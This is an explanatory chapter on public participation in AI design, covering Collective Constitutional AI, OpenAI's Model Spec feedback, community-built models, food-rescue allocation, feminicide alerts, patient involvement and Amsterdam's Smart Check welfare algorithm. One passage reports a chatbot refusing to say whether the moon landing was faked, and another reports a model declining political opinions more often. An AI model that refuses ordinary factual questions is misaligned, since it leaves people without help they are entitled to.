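All of these methods combine answers that people gave alone. In *deliberative annotation*, people label an item independently, exchange reasons, and then label it again. Mike Schaekermann and colleagues tried this with crowdworkers on one objective and one subjective task in "Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement" (2018). Discussion could make answers more accurate, but whether a group reached agreement on a case depended partly on how much its members had disagreed at the start, and why.

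Suppose a Riverside annotator explains that a councillor used the words "good enough for Riverside" to defend closing the district's library. Learning this leads four of the Hillside annotators to change their label to "insult", which now has a majority of seven to three. The other three may accept the fact but still see no insult, because they think a speaker's intention matters more than how the words sound to others. More discussion could clarify that disagreement but might not resolve it.

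The discussion could also go badly if the three Riverside annotators, who are outnumbered, gave in because they were tired of arguing. Agreement would then rise to 100 per cent, and a team that looked only at the final labels would think the discussion had worked.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show how strong this pressure can be. People judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they agreed with the actors only about a quarter as often. This suggests that a discussion group should never include just one Riverside resident. The newspaper can also collect the second round of labels privately and keep everyone's original labels, so it can see who changed and why.

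Splitting people into several small groups also helps, because it preserves some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, first alone and then in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's first guesses. Those questions had correct numerical answers, though, so the result is weaker evidence about judging insults.

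### Public votes as rules for a chatbot

A comment filter can learn from labelled comments, but a chatbot receives requests that nobody has labelled, so developers also give it general rules. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, these rules are a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace many of the labels that annotators would otherwise provide.

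In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it, and they left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

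Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on each other's statements but can't reply to them. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Some removals required judgment. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

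To choose among the 275, they used software to sort participants into two clusters according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was its approval rate in one cluster multiplied by its approval rate in the other:

score = P(agree | cluster A) × P(agree | cluster B)

This penalises statements that only one cluster likes. If cluster A is twice as large as B, a statement that 95 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B accept has 80 per cent support overall but scores only 0.475. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723.

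*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, still calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The score protects the smaller cluster, but the objection holds for communities too small to form a cluster. Suppose 5 per cent of each cluster belongs to a particular community, and all of them reject a statement that everybody else accepts. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. The method also can't settle a question on which the clusters completely disagree. If Hillside and Riverside were the two clusters, "This comment is an insult" and "This comment is not an insult" would both score zero, and the constitution would leave the question to the model.

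The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful and slightly preferred the standard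 model for harmlessness, though the paper labels the harmlessness measure inconsistently.

The models also behaved differently when asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. That fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, lists as an open question how closely a model follows any particular principle. Without such a measure, people who vote for a rule can't tell whether the model follows it. The participants also had no say in what should happen when two of their principles conflict, because the researchers left those trade-offs to the model.

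### What the companies do with public input

Anthropic has used a little of this work in its products. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from the public process. It reported seeking feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude for the new constitution it published in January 2026.

OpenAI started from an existing set of rules, its Model Spec, which is a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revision that drew on outside feedback and said the company was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that the views of more than 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec. LLMBase's news summary,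 *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), puts agreement at 80 per cent and says that participants came from more than 50 countries.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. According to Longterm Wiki, it adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants influenced the rules, but the company decided which objections to act on, so by a strict definition this is consultation. An average agreement of 80 per cent also doesn't distinguish scattered complaints from one community objecting to the same rule every time. OpenAI released the survey data, so other researchers can look for such patterns.

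OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document and says the company is "investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". This commits OpenAI to seeking public feedback but does not give the public a vote on the outcome.

### Communities that supply their own models

Instead of merging everyone's judgments into one model, a developer could keep them in separate models that work together. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, contacted 236 researchers around the world and collected 61 language models from them. They built systems from up to 32 of these, using 14 existing methods of three kinds:

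- *Routing*: software sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it.
- *Exchanging text*: the models read and revise each other's answers, or vote on them.
- *Combining weights*: software merges the numbers that determine how each model behaves.

Going from 2 models to 32 improved results by an average of 29 per cent. Across 15 tasks, the best systems outperformed Llama 3.1 405B by 17 per cent, even though Llama is more than twice as large as all 32 models combined. Llama and most of the contributed models date from 2024, so the comparison is not evidence about today's best systems.

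Part of the gain came from the variety of the models, not just their number. Feng and colleagues compared systems of eight models with different degrees of variety, such as eight copies of one model and eight different models. The most varied systems did 14 per cent better on average than the least varied.

They also tested whether contributors would benefit. Thirty people with no connection to the project compared answers from a combined system with answers from contributors' own models, without knowing which was which. In 2,250 judgments, they preferred the combined system 71 per cent of the time and the individual model 11 per cent, and the rest were ties.

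These results are good evidence for pooling skills but weaker evidence about conflicting values. Feng and colleagues included tests of cultural knowledge and of recognising which values a situation involves. On the values test, one combined system scored 77 per cent, against 54 to 56 per cent for the large single models. But recognising that two values are at stake doesn't settle which should prevail.

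The aggregation problem also recurs inside the system. If Riverside and Hillside each supplied a model trained on their own residents' labels, a router would have to choose which model to use for "Not bad, for Riverside". One of the 14 methods ends with a majority vote, so if seven of ten models came from Hillside, Riverside would be outvoted again. Some methods are also easy to manipulate. When two of eight models were malicious, one form of routing lost up to 73 per cent of its accuracy, and someone who contributed many copies of one model could control the methods that select a single model.

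Feng and colleagues acknowledge that participation was limited. All the contributors were academics, they participated only by agreeing to include a model they had already released, and the researchers ran the systems without collective governance. Still, contributors can withdraw a model, and the system can be rebuilt without it. Removing a contribution is much harder once the data has gone into a single large model. Few Riverside residents know how to train a model, so a community would probably need technical help before it could use this option.

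### One model for communities that disagree

Unlike a local newspaper, which can at least adjust its filter to one town, a general-purpose chatbot serves communities whose answers are incompatible. No voting method can give all of them the rule they want.

One response is to avoid taking sides. The model trained on the public constitution declined to give political opinions more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Declining can be sensible when someone asks a chatbot how to vote, but it doesn't work for the comment about Riverside, because leaving the comment up accepts Hillside's answer.

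Another response is to let the model's behaviour vary. OpenAI's February 2025 revision committed the company to letting people customise its models within limits. This works well for choices that affect only the user, such as how blunt the chatbot should be. But when a reply insults someone, that person is often not the one who asked for it. If a Hillside resident asks for a joke about Riverside, the model would apply Hillside's settings, even though the joke targets Riverside's residents.

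Guessing someone's values from where they live would make matters worse, because people within a group disagree so much. Letting users choose their own settings avoids the guess, but many will never change the default. The company still has to choose that default and decide which limits no community can change.

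## Whether participation makes models more relevant and fairer

People who give their time to an AI project usually expect a better system in return. To test whether they get one, somebody has to define "better" in a way that others can measure.

A system is *relevant* if it addresses a problem that its intended beneficiaries have, and they use it. Walkers never touch the pavement model's software, so here "use" means that crews act on its output. A system can meet either condition without the other. Riverside's residents might care far more about speeding cars than about pavements, so even a perfect pavement model would do little for them. Or the model might rank the right streets while the works engineer ignores the list. To check the first condition, the city could ask a random sample of residents about their problems before the project starts. To check the second, it could count a year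 later how many repairs followed the model's ranking.

A system is *fair* if it distributes its errors and benefits acceptably, by a stated measure. A model that reproduces the city's complaints finds 80 of the 100 dangerous segments in Hillside and 20 of the 100 in Riverside, a gap of 60 points. A model that found 20 in each district would have no gap but would find fewer segments overall, so the city should report the totals too. Affected people may prefer other measures. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants wrote their own criteria for judging a credit-rating model. Most wrote more than one criterion, and they also made rules about which facts the model could use.

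### Counting the projects

Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, searched three medical databases for articles published up to January 2023. They found community involvement in 21 of about 10,880 articles on AI in health care, or 0.2 per cent.

That percentage is rough, because the researchers estimated the total by assuming that a broad search contained the same share of duplicates as their narrow one. It is also probably too low, because the narrow search required the word "community" or "rural" and a form of "engage" or "involve" in the title or abstract, and could easily miss a project that worked with "patients".

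The details of the 21 projects are more discouraging than the percentage. Loftus and colleagues counted anywhere outside an academic hospital as a community setting, and all 21 articles qualified by using data from such places. One project analysed 158,714 Twitter posts from American health insurance programmes. Another recruited healthy volunteers from three suburbs to compare with diabetes patients, and neither project gave anyone a say in the system. Only one project, which built a program to detect likely child abuse from medical notes, included community stakeholders in the design, and they were local paediatricians and child protection staff.

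Mushkani's more recent atlas doesn't estimate the total number of AI projects, so it can't provide a newer percentage. But a few projects have reported what happened after people took part.

### Voting on where food should go

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers used to choose every recipient by hand, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe a year of work with the people involved to design an algorithm that recommends recipients. They wanted it to balance equity (food for organisations with greater need) against efficiency (short drives).

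The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. All but one were white. They included an animal shelter employee but no food pantry clients, partly because the charity had no contact details for the clients. Pantry staff spoke for them instead.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The descriptions covered factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. For participant i, the appeal of organisation x is

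uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x

which means multiplying each factor by that person's weight for it and adding up the results. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 0.6 for poverty and −0.4 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area, with 0.8 for poverty and 0.9 for travel, scores 0.12. A nearby pantry in a richer area, with 0.3 and 0.2, scores 0.10, so the volunteer's model narrowly prefers the poorer one. The software allows for some randomness in people's answers, so a few inconsistent choices don't ruin the estimate.

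Participants could then write their own scoring rules, and 15 later compared these with the model that the software had learned from their answers. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The method affected what people seemed to value. One employee's rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of organisations, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. The other eight participants left before this stage, so the final algorithm included eight models that their owners had never checked in this way.

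For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three organisations, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. Participants thought that votes should be weighted by people's roles, and the researchers averaged the weights participants proposed. The rankings in this example are invented, but the votes are real.

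| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | A, B, C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A |

B wins with 143 points, against 111 for A and 46 for C. If only first choices counted, A would beat B by 46 votes to 43. The Borda rule favours B because every group ranks it first or second. The staff still have a great deal of influence. Three employees share 46 votes and eight recipient organisations share 24, so each employee has about five times as many votes as each organisation.

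Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality between organisations with the Gini index, which is 0 if all receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
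| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median drive | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, so this is a good result, but it doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing at random among the organisations that could take the food gave an even lower Gini index, 32, though it didn't favour poorer areas. An engineer working alone could have written a formula that rewarded need and short drives, and the researchers didn't build one for comparison. Their measures of need were also among the factors that participants had weighed, so the test partly confirms that the algorithm followed its instructions. And because the test used old records, it couldn't show whether pantries would refuse deliveries or volunteers would turn down drives.

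Participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer lost trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave less weight to poverty, income and access to food than she did.

Her concern looks well founded, judging by the tool dispatchers use now. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes this later tool, which is also based on research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up the list those that are nearby or haven't received a donation recently. A dispatcher makes the final choice. The charity's staff had given the most weight to travel time and the last donation. The tool leaves out local food insecurity because the figures have geographical gaps, although the census data on poverty and income used in the 2019 algorithm might have served instead. The charity's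 lead dispatcher calls the tool "extremely helpful", which is some evidence of relevance, but Food Rescue Hero gives no measured results and doesn't mention the participants' voting models.

### Finding reports of feminicide

The evidence that participation makes models more relevant is stronger for a system that helps activists record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women. Official figures are often scarce or disputed, so activists across the Americas look for cases in the news and enter them in databases by hand. In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) set out to use participatory methods from the start, whereas most fairness research audits existing systems. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes the email alerts that researchers and activists designed together.

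Each group chooses search terms, a language and a region. Software collects matching articles, and a classifier scores how likely each one is to be relevant. Articles that score above a threshold, normally 0.75, go into the group's email. The software also puts together reports of the same killing, because activists said that reading about one death again and again was exhausting. For one American group, it collects about 15,000 articles a day and keeps roughly 140.

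Twenty-six groups were using the alerts when Bhargava and colleagues wrote. One activist reported finding 38 cases in a week, from sources she had never seen. These reports come from partners in the project, who may be inclined to speak well of it, but people are unlikely to keep using a tool they don't find useful in unpaid, painful work. Use fell when one of the system's news sources stopped working for more than three months, so even a relevant system needs maintenance.

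The results on fairness are mixed. The first English classifier, which learned from about 400 labelled articles, worked well for groups that record all feminicides. It worked poorly for American groups that record the killings of Black women, Indigenous women and trans people. News articles often leave out a victim's race or misgender her, so the classifier had few reliable words to use. Activists already knew about this pattern and helped design the system, but the first version still served some of them badly.

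The researchers then built separate datasets and models for these groups. To find killings by police, for example, one model identifies articles about police violence, and a second, trained only on such articles, identifies the feminicides among them. In early evaluations, the specialised models returned a "much higher fraction of relevant results", though Bhargava and colleagues don't give the figure.

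Even an exact figure would describe only the alerts that activists received. Activists would need a complete list of killings to know how many the system misses, and they do this work because no such list exists. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish only on Facebook or as PDF files, which the software can't collect. The groups that rely on those outlets probably still miss more cases than others do, however good their classifiers are.

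### What patients could change in a health project

AI-Multiply, a large British project, uses AI and medical records to study people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. In *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025) report that members of the public suggested the AI should predict quality of life, independence and periods of wellness. The researchers had chosen outcomes that the records contain, such as hospital readmission and death. According to a project log, the public contributors' priorities were not in the data.

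The organisers later set up hour-long online meetings between contributors and the junior researchers who make daily decisions about data and models. *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* (Reynolds, Mountain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 12 meetings. The table combines its findings with those of Thompson and colleagues.

| What contributors raised | What happened |
|---|---|
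| The importance of smoking and heavy drinking | A researcher added lifestyle factors to a model |
| Whether a new model was better than existing risk scores | The researcher decided to test it against those scores |
| The difference between age-related and other kidney disease | A researcher changed the analysis |
| How a model defined having several conditions | No change, because the modeller relied on clinicians for the definition |
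| Predicting wellness and quality of life | Researchers couldn't do it with the records they had |

Contributors could change what went into a model and how researchers tested it, but they had little influence over what it was built to predict. This is like letting Riverside's residents suggest extra facts about each street while the city keeps complaints as its labels. The contributors' changes could still be valuable. For example, testing a new model against existing risk scores might show that it adds nothing.

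Thompson and colleagues suggest that questionnaires asking patients about their own health could measure the missing outcomes, but these would have to become part of routine care before a project like this could use them. The team introduced a traffic-light system to show contributors which of their ideas were feasible with the available data.

In surveys after 11 of the meetings, eight researchers said the discussion would "definitely" influence their work and three said it might. The organisers ran these surveys for their own use. Neither paper reports whether any model became more accurate or fairer. Thompson and colleagues say it "remains an open question" whether better involvement improves the impact of research.

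### A simulated community

Templin, Song and colleagues tested a way of balancing community and physician judgments without recruiting anybody. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts an outcome such as whether a patient will take medicine as prescribed. The model receives two versions of each case, one representing a community member's view and the other a physician's. It gives each version a score and combines them:

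combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The software adjusts α during training, partly based on how well the predictions match feedback from the two groups. If α is 1, only the community score counts.

The researchers generated 10,000 cases and the feedback on them. The simulated community commented on every case and gave the true answer, except when a random error reversed it. The simulated physicians commented on only some cases and were biased towards saying that patients would take their medicine. α fell as the researchers made the community's feedback noisier and rose as they made the physicians more biased. When both kinds of feedback were poor, α settled near 0.5.

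Those responses are sensible, but when only one group's feedback was poor, the software tended to move α towards 0 or 1. This increased agreement with the feedback but made predictions somewhat less accurate. Predictions for the simulated patients were most accurate when α was between about 0.4 and 0.6.

Simulated feedback can't show that communities know something useful, because the researchers built that knowledge into the data. The simulated community made only random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, whereas the underreporting of illness among poorer Indians does not. A simulated community also can't get tired of answering, refuse to use the system, or object that taking the medicine is the wrong goal for a patient whom the medicine makes ill. Templin and colleagues accept that real feedback may differ in quality and frequency, and they want to test the method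 with patients and clinicians.

### The cost to participants

Real participation takes a lot of time. People who finished every stage of the food project gave perhaps five hours over a year and were paid $10 an hour for their help with the research. The eight who left early did so because their jobs or schedules changed. In AI-Multiply, an average of 19 contributors attended each of the 12 meetings, for a total of nearly 230 hours, not counting preparation.

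Some of that time was used poorly. At one meeting, on treatments for psoriasis, questions about the disease took up most of the hour and the researcher never got beyond an early slide. One contributor felt sidelined because the group hardly discussed her plans. Others had stayed quiet at earlier meetings because more knowledgeable members did most of the talking. The organisers responded by limiting meetings to ten contributors.

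The burden is easier to justify when the people who bear it also benefit, as the activists did when the alerts saved them time and distress. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation can cause "participation fatigue" when nothing changes. One AI-Multiply contributor asked researchers to explain their reasons whenever they reject a suggestion, which would take little effort.

Project teams also have to consider what else the participation budget could buy. The pavement city might find more of Riverside's dangerous streets if it spent the money on inspecting more streets there.

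### Why the cause is hard to identify

Existing evidence is hard to interpret because participation usually comes with extra money, time and attention. Researchers in AI, design and ethics worked on the food project for a year. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), most members of a team that continues the feminicide research had worked together for five years. Many models would improve with that much care, even if the people they affect had no influence over them.

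Most projects also have no comparison model. Templin and colleagues cite the FAITH! trial, in which researchers used community-based methods to develop a tool that detects weak pumping of the heart. The tool scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it doesn't show how well the tool would have done without the community's help. A randomised trial of a finished product has the same limitation. Templin and colleagues cite one in which Wysa, a chatbot that its makers developed with a focus on users, reduced depression and anxiety in people with chronic illnesses. The trial is evidence that the chatbot helps, but it didn't test whether this focus made a difference.

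Comparing existing participatory projects with ordinary ones could be misleading, because teams decide for themselves whether to involve people. Suppose there are 100 careful teams, whose models have a gap of 10 points between districts, and 100 careless teams, whose models have a gap of 30, and that participation changes neither gap. If 80 careful teams and 20 careless ones choose to involve residents, the average gap is 14 points in participatory projects and 26 in the others, so participation would seem to have cut the gap almost in half.

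The results of the food, feminicide and AI-Multiply projects come from the people who ran them. They were open about many problems, but organisers have an interest in success, and teams whose projects collapse may never write a paper. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of participation by training two chatbots that differed only in their constitutions, though they compared just one public constitution with one company's. *The Right to AI* proposes that future research compare participatory and non-participatory systems.

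### A trial that could isolate the effect

Suppose 108 cities are each about to commission a model that ranks pavements for repair. A lottery assigns 36 cities to each of three arrangements:

- *Ordinary development*: the city builds the model as it had planned.
- *Extra resources*: the city gets more money and three more months, which it can spend on anything except involving residents.
- *Participation*: the city gets the same money and time, but spends them on a paid panel of residents with written authority over the definition of danger, the labelling rule and the tests.

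Comparing the participation cities with the extra-resources cities would show what residents add beyond money and time, and comparing the extra-resources cities with the ordinary ones would show the effect of money and time alone.

A year after launch, surveyors who don't know which arrangement a city had would count the dangerous segments its crews had repaired, both citywide and in the worst-served district. To measure relevance, researchers would ask randomly chosen residents who weren't on the panel whether the repairs addressed problems they had.

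The surveyors would also need a definition of danger, and the choice could decide the result. If they looked only for cracks, a panel that had persuaded its city to fix slopes would seem to have failed. If they used the panel's own definition, the panel would have an unfair advantage. The researchers should choose several measures before the lottery, including falls and a definition written by residents of cities outside the trial, and publish the results for every measure.

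Some panels might persuade their cities not to build a model. Those cities would have to stay in the analysis, and surveyors would check their streets as they would in any other city.

The number of cities follows from a standard formula for comparing two averages:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of cities in each group, σ is how much results normally vary between cities, and δ is the smallest benefit worth detecting. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If repair rates vary by 15 percentage points, each group needs 36 cities to detect a benefit of 10 points and 142 to detect a benefit of 5. A small trial could therefore easily miss a useful benefit.

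The result would also apply only to the kind of participation the trial tested. Participation usually means late consultation, according to research cited in *Participatory AI* (2025). Even if the trial showed that late consultation made no difference, giving participants early authority over labels might.

Researchers could run a cheaper trial in one city by randomly assigning several development teams to work with or without residents, then testing all their models on the same surveyed streets. That would measure the effect of participation on the models but not on whether crews used them. Templin and colleagues also suggest a *stepped-wedge* trial as one possible design for PiPrO, in which every site eventually gets the new arrangement, in random order. Cities may accept this more readily, since none would miss out on participation altogether.

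Organisations that match volunteers with charities would be a good place to start testing the effect of participation, because they can measure results quickly. Stanford University (2026) describes two large field experiments with a fairer matching algorithm at VolunteerMatch. The number of opportunities that received at least one response rose by 8 per cent, with no significant fall in total matches. Those experiments tested the algorithm, but a similar one could compare a version that volunteers and charities helped design with one that engineers built alone on the same budget.

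## Whether participants can change or stop a system

Few residents' panels hold written authority over a model. When Amsterdam asked a council of welfare recipients and advocates about a new algorithm in 2021, the council could only give advice. It told the city to abandon the project, but the city continued for another 20 months.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city official supplied for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate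 fewer people, catch more of the faulty applications and treat groups more equally.

Officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each fact about an applicant adds to the risk score. The final version used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. If an application scored above 0.56, an employee checked whether it needed investigating.

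Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It was meant to identify applications with serious errors, and its training label, "investigation-worthy", was based on city staff's conclusions. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. If staff had been quicker to suspect one group, the model could learn to do the same. The data also left out applicants whom nobody had investigated, so they contained no errors that caseworkers had missed. More than half of the training cases carried the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

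### What the council objected to

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, took questions and came back for two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam, a website where the city shares its research, lists three objections:

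- Treating age and similar characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. The council put fraud at about 3 per cent of applications.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it did not stop the project. Its data protection officer, the city's personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that "everyone was against it".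 After six months the council stopped taking part.

### What the tests found

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained results from the city for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
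| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because their flags were more often mistaken. The city made the defensible value judgment that the burden of unjustified investigations should be spread evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

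All but the top row also depend on the labels. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group labelled as needing no investigation, about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. The remaining 47 and 60 per cent were labelled as worth investigating. If the people who decided this were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's "correct" flags were mistakes, and none of these measures would reveal them.

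Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst and were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. In response, the team reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had labelled investigation-worthy and more to those they had cleared, and doing the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap in how likely applicants were to be wrongly flagged, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as a gap that disadvantaged full-time parents. When groups differ in how often the label applies, correcting one measure of fairness generally makes another worse.

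The reweighted model screened nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the training data had made faulty applications look far more common than they are. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias.

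In the city's more favorable account, Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports objects that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly. The audit also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself. It also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

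"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, which is 22 per cent more. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. A pilot of this size could raise a serious suspicion of bias without establishing whether the model is biased.

### What the council had foreseen

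The council warned about discrimination before the city had tested the model on recent applications, and the tests supported its warning. But the council had objected to particular variables, and removing such variables was not enough, because bias appeared in a model that did not use age, gender or nationality. The council also did not predict which groups would suffer, that the bias would change direction after reweighting, or that the model would increase the number of investigations, all of which took data and statisticians to discover.

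The objection about proportionality was different because no pilot result could settle it. Even a model with equal error rates would have processed every applicant's data to find a few faulty applications, and somebody had to decide how much loss of privacy was justified to catch those errors.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and he later told councillors that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher advising the city, had recommended stopping, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Members of the project team wanted another year or so to improve the model. The elected city council endorsed the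 alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council changed the model's inputs but did not stop the project. It may have made politicians more alert to discrimination, though no evidence shows how much. The test for validating a label is whether an objection can change the outcome. By that test, the council had real influence over the model's variables but almost none over whether the model should exist.

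Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the pilot was biased in the same direction. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the city had chosen to return to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said her council had always said so. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on living costs, paperwork and its distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied.

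In January 2024, soon after the algorithm ended, the city abolished the council, stating that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The municipality's decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) does not mention Smart Check, so it is not evidence of retaliation. The *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members. The city executive appoints them and must explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time, usually within six weeks, but does not have to follow it. Former members of the old council cannot join. A later amendment (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) opened membership to people the executive judges to have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients.

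### Participation-washing and the legibility trap

In "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of *participation-washing*, a name modelled on "greenwashing" for participation that mainly improves an organisation's image. An organisation can consult people briefly, change little and present the result as something the community helped to make. Sloane and colleagues also pointed out that machine learning already relies on a great deal of unrecognised participation, such as the free labelling people do when they solve image puzzles to prove they are human.

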